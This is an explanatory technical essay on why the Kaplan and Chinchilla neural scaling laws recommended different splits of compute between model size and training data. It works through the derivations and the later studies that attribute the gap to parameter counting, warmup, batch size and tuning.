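# Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws disagreed, and what that says about extrapolation

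## The two scaling laws and how far apart they were

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to a set of training runs, that predicts how a model's performance changes as its size, training data or computing budget grows. Developers of large language models rely on these laws because they can rarely afford to train their largest models twice. They train many small models, fit a line to the results and extend it. Two of these laws became standard references. OpenAI published the first in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and DeepMind published the second in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Both teams asked how to split a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more training text. Their answers differed by more than a factor of ten at the scale of the largest models then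 in use.

### The quantities involved

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss, L, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Because text is not perfectly predictable, even the best possible model would have some loss, called the irreducible loss, E.

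The parameters, N, are the model's adjustable weights, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. Each parameter costs about two operations per token on the way forward, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

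C ≈ 6 × N × D

At a fixed C, then, doubling the model halves the text it can train on.

The two papers define N and C slightly differently. A model's embedding parameters are the vectors it holds at the input, one for every token in its vocabulary. The output head turns the model's internal vector into a score for each of those tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters out of N and the output head's operations out of C, while Hoffmann and colleagues included both.

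At each training step, the optimizer uses a batch of tokens to adjust the model's weights, and the learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. A learning-rate schedule varies the learning rate over the run, typically with a short warmup from near zero followed by a long decay, often along a cosine curve. Researchers have to choose the length of the decay before the run starts.

Both teams expressed the best model size for a given budget, N*, as a power law, N* = k × C^a. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

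log N* = log k + a × log C

which is the equation of a straight line. On a plot with logarithmic axes the exponent a is the slope, and the constant k only moves the line up or down. This a is the allocation exponent. Because N × D = C/6, the best number of tokens must grow as C^(1−a), so one exponent settles both halves of the split. With a = 0.73, ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times the tokens. With a = 0.50, both grow 3.2 times.

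### Kaplan and colleagues: 0.88, adjusted to 0.73

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. Their training data was WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By default, they trained models of every size for 250,000 steps on batches of 524,288 tokens, or about 131 billion tokens in all, with a learning rate that warmed up over 3,000 steps and then followed a cosine decay to zero.

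They did not need a separate run for each budget. A long run passes through every smaller budget on its way, so for any C they could look up the loss of each model at the step where it had used C operations, and note which model was lowest. The best sizes they found this way lie close to a line with a slope of 0.88. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, write this raw law out as

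N* = 1.6 × 10^9 × (C / 8.64 × 10^19)^0.88

where 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs is one petaflop/s-day, a day's work for a machine doing 10^15 operations a second.

Kaplan and colleagues did not regard 0.88 as their result, because the fixed batch size had wasted compute. Earlier work had suggested that there is a critical batch size, above which larger batches bring diminishing returns, and that it rises as the loss falls. They estimated it as 2 × 10^8 / L^(1/0.21) tokens and used it to convert the compute of each run into C_min, the smaller amount that would have reached the same loss with very small batches:

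C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

Here B is the batch size in tokens and B_crit the critical one. At a loss of 5 the formula divides the compute by about 6.6; at a loss of 3, by about 1.5. The correction thus moves the small, high-loss runs much further left on the plot than the large ones, and the line flattens. The adjusted law is

N* = 1.3 × 10^9 × (C_min / 8.64 × 10^19)^0.73

Kaplan et al. also fitted a formula for loss in terms of model size and training steps. Minimizing that loss at fixed compute gave nearly the same slope, 0.71.

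"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that the best number of training tokens grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute. Most of that growth can go into bigger batches, since the number of training steps hardly rises. The paper recommends training very large models and stopping well before their loss levels off, and says that "big models may be more important than big data."

### Hoffmann and colleagues: about 0.50

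Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the allocation exponent in three ways.

1. Training curves: they trained each model size for four different lengths, then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This gave a = 0.50.
2. IsoFLOP curves: they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, trained models of many sizes at each, plotted final loss against size and took the bottom of the valley. This gave a = 0.49.
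3. A loss surface: they fitted one formula for L(N, D) to all the final losses and calculated the optimum from it. This gave a = 0.46, though Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found errors in the fit.

Repeating the IsoFLOP analysis on two other datasets gave 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code. All of these estimates are well below 0.73.

The third method is worth following through, because it shows where an allocation exponent comes from. The loss surface is

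L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third (where B is now a fitted constant, not a batch size) the penalty for having finite data. At a fixed budget D = C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and swells the third. The minimum is where the two effects cancel, that is, where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

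α × A × N^(−α−1) = β × B × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1)

Collecting the powers of N on one side gives

N^(α+β) = (αA / βB) × (C/6)^β

and taking the root gives

N* = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

So a = β/(α+β), and by the same steps the number of tokens grows with exponent α/(α+β). If the two penalties fade at the same rate, α equals β and a is one half. If the penalty for a small model fades faster, α is larger than β and extra compute should go mostly to data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the fitted values to four decimals as α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, so a is 0.2849/0.6241, or about 0.46. The exponent a depends only on the ratio of α to β, so a modest error in either one changes it.

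Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their law directly. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, the three methods put the best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained a model at the top of that range, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It clearly beat Gopher, scoring higher on nearly every evaluation, including 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The team acknowledged that this was only one comparison at large scale.

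### The gap at Chinchilla's budget

Chinchilla's training compute was 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or 5.88 × 10^23 FLOPs, which is about 6,800 petaflop/s-days. For that budget, the adjusted Kaplan law predicts an optimal model size of 1.3 × 10^9 × 6,800^0.73, or about 820 billion parameters. Dividing the FLOPs by six times that number gives about 120 billion training tokens. The raw law predicts a model more than four times as large as the adjusted law does.

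| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan law, raw (0.88) | 3.8 trillion | 26 billion | 0.007 |
| Kaplan law, adjusted (0.73) | 820 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| Chinchilla as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The middle row treats the whole budget as C_min, which widens the gap. A real run at the critical batch size uses twice C_min, and halving the budget before applying the law lowers the answer to about 490 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have halved the budget in a smaller trial at 10^21 FLOPs, where they took the Kaplan optimum to be 4.68 billion parameters, against 2.86 billion by their own first method. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. At Chinchilla's budget, the two laws disagree on model size by a factor of seven to twelve, depending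 on whether the budget is halved.

Most of that factor comes from the distance between Chinchilla's compute budget and the budget at which the two laws agree. Hoffmann and colleagues put the optimum at one billion parameters for 1.21 × 10^20 FLOPs. A line of slope 0.50 through that point crosses the adjusted Kaplan line near 1.3 × 10^19 FLOPs, at roughly 330 million parameters, ignoring the difference in what the two teams counted. That size is well inside the range that Kaplan and colleagues trained. Compute grows about 44,000-fold from the crossing to Chinchilla's budget, and the slopes differ by 0.23, so the optimal model sizes on the two lines end up a factor of 44,000^0.23, or about 12, apart.

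Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that their law for loss against compute must eventually fail. Extended far enough, it predicts a lower loss than their law for loss against data allows, given how slowly the data grows with compute. They estimated that the two laws would begin to contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Chinchilla's compute budget was just below that estimate.

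### How each law shaped the models of its time

The 2020 law encouraged developers to put their compute into larger models. Porian and colleagues say it influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 at eight sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Gopher was also trained on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens. Still, developers followed the law's general direction more than its exact numbers. At GPT-3's compute budget, the adjusted formula gives at least 300 billion parameters, well above the 175 billion OpenAI chose.

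After 2022, developers shifted toward smaller models trained on more data. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) cited the Chinchilla result for this approach but used even more data than Chinchilla recommended, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run once in use. Its 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget, and many developers now deliberately train well past it to make their models cheaper to run.

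### The first explanation

One of the two reasons Hoffmann and colleagues gave for the different results was model size. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many in the earlier study had fewer than 100 million. They saw a slight bend in the relation between compute and the lowest loss, so extrapolating from small models gives different predictions than extrapolating from large ones.

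The other difference, which Hoffmann and colleagues discussed at more length, was the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues set the decay to last about 130 billion tokens regardless of the training budget, and used losses measured partway through. At that stage the learning rate is still high, and the loss is worse than it would have been if the decay had finished there. This makes short training look less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this bias contributed to Kaplan's conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. They matched the decay to the number of training tokens, and showed that a decay more than 25% longer than the training run clearly raises the final loss.

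A mismatched schedule can, however, raise the loss without changing the exponent. The optimal size at a given budget is the size of the model with the lowest loss, so if the mismatch hurts all the models about equally, the optimal size stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues conjectured that the mismatch explained the gap, but they did not show that it changes the exponent. When Porian and colleagues tested the explanation two years later, it accounted for very little of the gap.

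## Leaving out embedding parameters when models are small

Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of their model sizes, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. The choice hardly matters in a model with billions of parameters, but embeddings can make up most of a very small model, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries however small the other layers are. Pearce and Song argue that this difference in counting, together with the small size of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained, explains most of the gap between the exponents 0.73 and 0.50. Porian and colleagues, working at the same time, named a closely related omission, the compute used by the output head, as one of three causes.

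Looking up a token's vector takes almost no arithmetic, but the output head, which has the same shape as the embedding table, uses as much arithmetic per weight as any other layer. Pearce and Song count one such matrix and assign it the full six operations per weight per token.

### Converting one count into the other

Write N for the parameters without embeddings and N_T for the total. A Transformer with l layers and internal vectors of width d has about 12 × l × d² parameters outside the embeddings, and v × d inside them, where v is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose that larger models grow deeper and wider together, so that the ratio of width to depth stays at some value r. Then N = 12d³/r, which means that the width, and the embeddings with it, grow only as the cube root of N:

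N_T = N + ω × N^(1/3), where ω = v × (r/12)^(1/3)

Pearce and Song checked this against the models Hoffmann and colleagues listed, which have 44 million to 16 billion total parameters. When they let the exponent vary, they got 0.34, close to one third, with ω = 47,491. For a vocabulary of 32,000, this ω implies a width about 39 times the depth. Embeddings make up half of the model's parameters when N = ω^1.5, or about 10 million.

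The next step is to put this into Chinchilla's loss surface. If compute also leaves out the embeddings, C = 6ND and the number of tokens is C/(6N), so

L(N, C) = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B × (6N/C)^β

Only the second term differs from the version with total parameters. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the budget at which a model of size N is optimal:

C = 6N × (βB/αA)^(1/β) × (N + ωN^(1/3))^((1+α)/β) / (N + (ω/3)N^(1/3))^(1/β)

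This reduces to the ordinary power law when ω = 0, but when ω is positive it curves on logarithmic axes and so is not a power law.

### The exponent at each size

A curve still has a slope at every point. Pearce and Song call this slope g, and it is the local exponent: the power law that the curve resembles near one model size. Writing n for N^(2/3), their formula is

1/g = 1 − t/β + (1 + α) × s/β

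with s = (n + ω/3)/(n + ω) and t = (n + ω/9)/(n + ω/3).

The quantity s is the percentage by which the total parameter count grows when N grows by 1%. It rises from one third in tiny models to one in large ones.

For the constants, take the ones Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI obtained by refitting Hoffmann's data: α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. At N = 10 million, n is 46,416, s is 0.663 and t is 0.830. The formula gives 1/g = 1 − 2.270 + 2.442 = 1.172, so g is 0.85. The same calculation at other sizes gives:

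| N (without embeddings) | Total parameters | Share in embeddings | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.3 million | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 20 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 122 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 5% | 0.54 |

For very large models, N and N_T are nearly equal, and the exponent approaches β/(α+β), or 0.51. For very small models, N_T grows only as N^(1/3), so the part of the loss due to limited model size falls as N^(−α/3) and the exponent is β/(α/3 + β), or 0.76.

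The hump in between arises because s itself rises as the model grows. While embeddings dominate, making the other layers 10% bigger adds less than 4% to the total parameter count, which is the only measure of model size that affects the loss on this surface. As the embeddings' share shrinks, the same 10% adds more. The return on enlarging those layers therefore improves as the model grows, and the optimal size climbs faster with compute than it would at either end. Around one million parameters, it grows almost in proportion to compute.

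### Refitting over Kaplan's range

Kaplan and colleagues fitted one straight line across this hump. To imitate them, Pearce and Song used the loss surface to generate artificial training curves for 20 model sizes over nearly the same range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings. They picked the best model at each budget and fitted a power law. The slope was 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann's original ones. With total parameters, the same two surfaces give 0.51 and 0.46. Changing the count and the range of sizes adds about 0.27 in either case, slightly more than the published gap.

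The fitted slope is an average over all the model sizes, so it is a poor guide to the slope for the largest models, which is what matters for extrapolation. At 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size Kaplan and colleagues trained, the local exponent is already down to 0.53. On this account, their largest models were big enough to show nearly the Chinchilla slope, but the smaller models raised the fitted slope.

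### The mismatch in the loss exponent

The two teams also disagreed about how fast the lowest reachable loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues fitted L ∝ C^(−0.057). Under Chinchilla's loss formula, the optimal N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The model-size term A/N^α therefore shrinks as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and the data term shrinks at the same rate. The loss exponent is then αβ/(α+β), which is 0.155 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.178 with Epoch AI's, both about three times Kaplan's figure.

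Much of the difference lies in what each exponent describes. Kaplan's formula has no irreducible loss, so 0.057 is the rate at which the whole loss falls. The Chinchilla figure applies only to L − E, the part that training can remove. If L − E falls with exponent γ, the slope of the whole loss on logarithmic axes is

γ × (L − E)/L

With E = 1.817, training can remove about 56% of a loss of 4.1, so an exponent of 0.178 gives a slope of 0.10. At a loss of 2.5, the slope is just under 0.05. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) saw the same effect in six models from Pythia, an openly released family of language models. When they left E out of the fit, the exponent for loss against model size changed by nearly a factor of two, and the squared error was almost ten times larger.

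Leaving out embedding parameters flattens the line further, mostly at the small end. Actual compute is 23 times the non-embedding figure for a run with N = 100,000, but only 1.05 times for a run with N = 1 billion. The small runs therefore move far to the left on the plot while the large ones barely move, which spreads the same fall in loss over a wider range of compute.

These two distortions partly offset each other. On total compute, the slope of the whole loss would drop from about 0.12 at a loss of 5.8 to 0.05 at a loss of 2.5, a visible bend. On non-embedding compute, Epoch AI's constants give slopes of 0.064, 0.078 and 0.048 at 100,000, 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and a straight line fits the curve closely. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's formula to their artificial curves, they got a slope of 0.069 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.066 with Hoffmann's, somewhat above Kaplan's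 0.057. They speculate that Kaplan and colleagues chose a formula without E because a straight line fitted well.

### How much the argument proves

The derivation assumes Chinchilla's loss surface, so it cannot be evidence that the surface is right. It does show that the two results are compatible, because if Hoffmann and colleagues were right, a team that excluded embedding parameters and trained models of the sizes Kaplan's team used should have found an exponent near 0.73.

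Even the simulation involves an extrapolation. Its smallest model has 790 parameters outside the embeddings and about 440,000 in total, a hundredth of the size of the smallest model in Hoffmann's study, and nobody had checked that the fitted loss surface holds there. The simulation also leaves out batch size. Kaplan's slope was 0.88 before correcting for batch size and 0.73 after, so the close match depends partly on which number is used for comparison. Pearce and Song call their explanation "first order" and list differences in data, tokenizers and position embeddings that it ignores.

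Their only independent evidence is a small experiment. They trained five models with between 0.8 and 4.6 million total parameters on BookCorpus, a collection of books, using 262 or 524 million tokens each and the best of four learning rates. The allocation exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings for the same runs. Changing the learning-rate scheme moved the exponent much less. The models were unusual. They read 16 tokens at a time, and the smallest was almost entirely an embedding table, because with a vocabulary of 50,257 its internal vectors could be at most 16 wide. Five models spanning a factor of six in size are also weak evidence for a slope. Still, the result doesn't depend on Chinchilla's surface, and the shift is about as large as the derivation predicts.

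Two later studies found the same shift in other models. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on 100-token sequences. With embeddings included, the exponents for parameters and data were nearly equal, in a ratio of 0.94. Without embeddings, the parameter exponent was 0.742 and the data exponent was 0.386. The two should add up to one, not 1.13, so the parameter exponent agrees with Kaplan's 0.73 less closely than it appears to. The team got the shift without changing the learning-rate schedule.

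Saunders, Ren and He (2026) give the cleaner demonstration in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, which studies networks whose units pass on only zeros and ones. They analyzed the same runs using three different parameter counts. The allocation exponent was 0.75 without embeddings or the output head, 0.62 with the output head included, and 0.56 with everything included. All three lines fit about equally well, with an R² of about 0.996, so a researcher who had picked the wrong count could not have told from the fit. The study covers only four compute budgets, the largest of them 10^19 FLOPs, and dropping one budget at a time moves the 0.56 to between 0.53 and 0.62. That range is narrower than the 0.19 difference between the highest and lowest exponents from the three counts.

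### Which miscounts change the exponent

Hoffmann's parameter counts are ambiguous. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the size of all 50 models from their published dimensions. The standard formula did not reproduce any of the reported sizes, with discrepancies ranging from 3.6% to 15.2%. A modified formula, which counts five attention matrices per layer instead of four, matched 44 of the 50. But when Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the loss surface with each set of counts (reported, standard and modified), the constants barely changed, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20.

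Schaeffer and colleagues distorted the parameter counts on purpose to explain why an error of 15% is harmless when leaving out embeddings is not. First they multiplied every count by the same constant c. Since A/(cN)^α equals (A/c^α)/N^α, a fit can absorb the error by adjusting A, leaving α unchanged. The recommended number of tokens per parameter shifts equally at every budget.

Then they added or subtracted the same number of parameters for every model. This is a large relative change for a small model and a negligible one for a large model, so it tilts and bends the line in a way that adjusting A cannot undo. The fitted α was 0.199 with about 40 million parameters subtracted and 0.481 with about 40 million added. With β held at 0.366, those values correspond to allocation exponents of 0.65 and 0.43. Subtracting parameters, as Kaplan and colleagues in effect did, raises the allocation exponent.

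A fixed number only roughly approximates the embedding parameter count, which grows slowly with the model. Another of the distortions, raising every count to a power s, comes closer to what happens in the smallest models. It divides the fitted α by s. Where embeddings dominate, N grows as the cube of N_T, so s is 3 and the result is α/3, which matches Pearce and Song's limit for tiny models.

### Which count to use

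Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters. They point to evidence that embeddings hold meaningful structure, such as directions that correspond to places and dates, and see no reason to treat them as mere translation. But whether loss follows a cleaner law in total or in non-embedding parameters is an empirical question, and *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports evidence for leaving embeddings out. It fitted the same data both ways. The two fits predicted loss about equally well near the training runs, but further from those runs the fit without embeddings had less than a quarter of the error. If that holds generally, it counts against the assumption behind the whole derivation, that an embedding parameter reduces loss as much as any other.

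In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) doubt that the way parameters are counted matters much. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, searching hundreds of combinations of training settings, and all six ways of counting produced a reasonable law. They think poor tuning is the real hazard at this scale. Their result conflicts less with the others than it seems to, because they compared how well each law describes loss, whereas in the runs of Saunders and colleagues the count changed the implied split between parameters and data.

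When fitting small models, it is safest to calculate the exponent both with and without embedding parameters and see whether it changes. The choice makes almost no difference at Chinchilla's size, because embeddings are about 0.3% of a model with 70 billion parameters by Pearce and Song's formula.

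## Warmup, batch size and other training settings

Pearce and Song tried to explain Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the raw exponent of 0.88. Porian's team rebuilt Kaplan's training setup, confirmed that it gave a high exponent, and changed one setting after another until the exponent fell to Hoffmann's 0.50.

### The experiment

The study draws on more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. These parameter counts include the output head but not the input embeddings. The team trained on two datasets. OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens and is similar to Kaplan's data, while RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens from a general web crawl and is closer to Hoffmann's. The models used a newer architecture based on Llama, but the batch size, warmup and decay matched Kaplan's.

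"Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models" measured loss at 12 compute budgets, each double the one before, from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs. It took the optimal model size at each budget from an IsoFLOP curve and fitted the allocation exponent to those sizes.

| Training setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 | Optimal tokens per parameter (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
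| Kaplan's settings and parameter count | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output head counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay also matched to each budget | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and β2 tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The 95% confidence intervals on RefinedWeb extend no more than about 0.02 either way, so even the smallest of these steps is probably real. The final experiment drops the decay again, so its 0.497 should be compared with 0.602. The fall from 0.835 then has three parts of similar size: 0.129 from the output head, 0.104 from the warmup and 0.105 from tuning.

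### Why each fault steepens the line

Kaplan's count leaves out 94% of the smallest model's parameters but only 8% of the largest model's, so small models look better than they are at low compute budgets, and the low end of the line drops.

Kaplan's 3,000-step warmup, during which the learning rate climbs, took 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At the lowest compute budget in the new study, a model with 5 million parameters can train on only about 400 million tokens, so its training ends a quarter of the way through the warmup. A bigger model would get fewer tokens and stop at an even lower learning rate. The best model at that budget is therefore smaller, and trained for longer, than it would be with a shorter warmup. At the highest budget, a 900-million-parameter model trains on 4.7 billion tokens, and the warmup takes up only about a third of them. The long warmup thus reduces the optimal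 model size much more at low budgets than at high ones.

Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one that lasts as many tokens as the model has parameters. On a 108-million-parameter model, warmups from a quarter of that length to eight times that length gave nearly the same loss. With a warmup sixteen times as long, which is close to Kaplan's, the loss was about 0.05 higher.

The batch size has much the same effect. At Kaplan's 524,288 tokens per batch, 400 million tokens give fewer than 800 weight updates. For the same compute, a smaller model trains on more tokens and so gets more updates, which favors undersized models at low budgets.

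To find better settings, the team did 642 training runs on six models of up to 221 million parameters, then fitted power laws for how the best batch size and learning rate change with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the resulting batch size rose from about 41,000 tokens to 1.3 million, and the learning rate fell from 0.013 to 0.0024.

They also had to tune β2, a less familiar setting of their optimizer, AdamW. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of the squared gradient (the gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) and uses it to scale the weight's updates. β2 is the share of the old average kept at each step. The average covers about the last 20 steps at the common value of 0.95 and about the last 100 at 0.99. Small batches need the longer average because their gradients are noisy. With β2 fixed at 0.95, small batches did poorly and the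 best batch size no longer followed a clean trend.

The losses fit this explanation. Shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each cut the loss by up to 0.5 at low budgets, but made little difference at high budgets.

The effect of each correction on the exponent could still depend on their order, since a long warmup and a large batch both make short runs perform worse. In one further experiment, the team tuned the settings first, keeping Kaplan's parameter count and warmup, and the exponent fell from 0.835 to 0.717. That drop of 0.118 is close to the drop of 0.105 when tuning came last, so the contribution from tuning looks fairly stable. There is no similar check on the corrections to parameter count and warmup.

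### The verdict on learning-rate decay

Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the disagreement mainly to Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, a cosine decay over 131 billion tokens. But at the budgets in question, the best models never train on more than 10 billion tokens, by which point the schedule has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Kaplan's team therefore measured its optimal model sizes at a nearly constant learning rate.

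The conjecture does not explain the gap. Giving every model and budget its own full learning-rate decay moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and the tuned experiment reached 0.497 with no decay at all.

Learning rate decay lowers the loss, and Porian and colleagues found that the benefit grows with compute. But it seems to help the models compared at each compute budget by similar amounts. A long warmup changes which of them has the lowest loss because it harms models trained on few tokens far more than models trained on many.

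The word "schedule" could also include warmup, which would make Hoffmann and colleagues partly right. Porian and colleagues rejected this reading because Hoffmann's team varied only the decay in the experiment they offered as evidence, and because later researchers took the conjecture to be about decay.

Pearce and Song reached the same verdict with their five tiny models, counting all parameters and comparing four training schemes:

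| Learning rate | Decay | Allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for every model | None | 0.58 |
| Best for each model | None | 0.49 |
| Best for each model | One run per model, decaying over the full run | 0.46 |
| Best for each model | Six runs per model, each with its own decay | 0.49 |

They describe the single-decay scheme as Kaplan's and the six-run scheme as Hoffmann's. If the conjecture were right, switching from Kaplan's scheme to Hoffmann's should have lowered the exponent substantially. Instead, the exponent rose by 0.03, which may be noise with so few models. Choosing the learning rate separately for each model had three times as large an effect.

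Researchers have since used this result to save compute, because one run at a constant learning rate can replace many shorter ones. For example, *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) cites it to justify training without warmup or decay. The result may not hold in other fields. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which trains networks to approximate physics calculations, a constant learning rate gave significantly worse scaling than a cosine decay.

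### Two accounts of the same gap

The figure of 0.717 connects the two 2024 explanations because tuning the batch size directly, with Kaplan's other choices left in place, gives almost the same exponent as the formula Kaplan's team used to correct for batch size. The adjusted law corrected this fault well, but it was only one of three.

The two papers still disagree about what lowers the exponent from roughly 0.72 to 0.50. Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of the drop to how parameters are counted, while Porian and colleagues attribute a large share to warmup. The optimal models in the 0.717 experiment ranged from about 2.5 million to 600 million parameters by Kaplan's count. Over that range, Pearce and Song's formula gives an average exponent of about 0.70 from the counting method alone. If the formula holds for these models, the long warmup adds very little once the batch size is right,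 even though it added 0.10 when the batch was too large. Running the experiment with tuned settings, a short warmup and Kaplan's count would settle this, but the main results do not include such a run.

The evidence for the warmup effect is nonetheless direct, and comes from experiments that used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's. Pearce and Song regard the two papers as complementary, and describe theirs as identifying the main cause from published information alone.

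### How well the corrected law holds up

When extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, the tuned law gives a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. This is about a 23,000-fold increase in compute, so an error of 0.01 in the exponent would change the predicted size by at least 10%. The agreement is impressive, but it is with Hoffmann's law rather than new data, so it can't show that both laws are right at that scale.

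Porian and colleagues also tested the law on a new run, a much shorter extrapolation. They trained the 901-million-parameter model with 8 × 10^19 FLOPs, three times their highest budget, using settings calculated from their power laws. The loss was 2.943, in line with the predicted curve, and twelve other combinations of batch size and learning rate all did worse. The curve, a power law with an irreducible loss, extrapolated well only for the tuned experiment. They suggest that a predictable loss curve is a sign of well-chosen settings.

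A more serious worry is that the test may be circular. Every run in the tuning sweep used 20 tokens per parameter, which is Hoffmann's estimate of the optimal ratio. The chosen settings might favor models trained at that ratio, and so help produce the exponent they were being used to test.

The authors reply that tuning for small models with many tokens per parameter would have gained little, because those runs had enough updates for the original settings to suit them. They also used losses from partway through the sweep to estimate the best settings at lower ratios, then corrected the IsoFLOP curves. The correction moved the exponent by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's. This check covers only models of up to 220 million parameters, and it assumes that the penalty above 20 tokens per parameter mirrors the one below. But the optimal ratios they found were 14 to 16, which is below 20, where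 they had measurements. Circularity therefore seems unlikely to account for much of the result.

The effect of the training text is less settled. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, in its 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM, found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and 0.524 on its main dataset, according to the survey of exponents in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). DeepSeek attributed the difference to data quality, arguing that cleaner text favors larger models, which might explain part of the gap between Kaplan and Hoffmann. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on OpenWebText2. They suspect that DeepSeek repeated some of the text, since the dataset is small for the compute involved, though some of their own larger runs may have repeated it up to four times. A difference of 0.05 is far too small to explain Kaplan-like exponents of 0.88, or even 0.73.

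### Whether tuning still moves the exponent

Later evidence is mixed. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters at a constant learning rate and estimated an exponent of 0.458 from the training curves. The exponent was 0.513 with the learning rate halved and 0.597 with a short decay added at the end of training. The decay result appears to contradict the finding that decay hardly matters.

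However, the altered runs stopped at 100 to 110 billion tokens, while the main ones continued to 350 billion. Cutting the main runs off at 100 billion is enough alone to give an exponent of 0.499. From that baseline, halving the learning rate changes the exponent by only 0.014, and decay changes it by about 0.10. Even the figure for decay is doubtful, because the decayed runs start at 11 billion tokens. For a 50-million-parameter model, that is 220 tokens per parameter, far past the optimum, so the low compute budgets have few useful points. When McLeish and colleagues fitted a loss surface instead, neither change moved the exponent by more than 0.03.

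Porian and colleagues expected most such faults to disappear with scale, because the output head becomes negligible, any fixed warmup becomes relatively short, and large models are less sensitive to their settings. Whether this happens depends on the model size at which the settings were tuned. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that a learning rate tuned on the smallest model and reused unchanged did well at intermediate sizes but wasted a substantial amount of compute at the largest. Because a fault like this hurts large models most, it would presumably flatten the fitted line.

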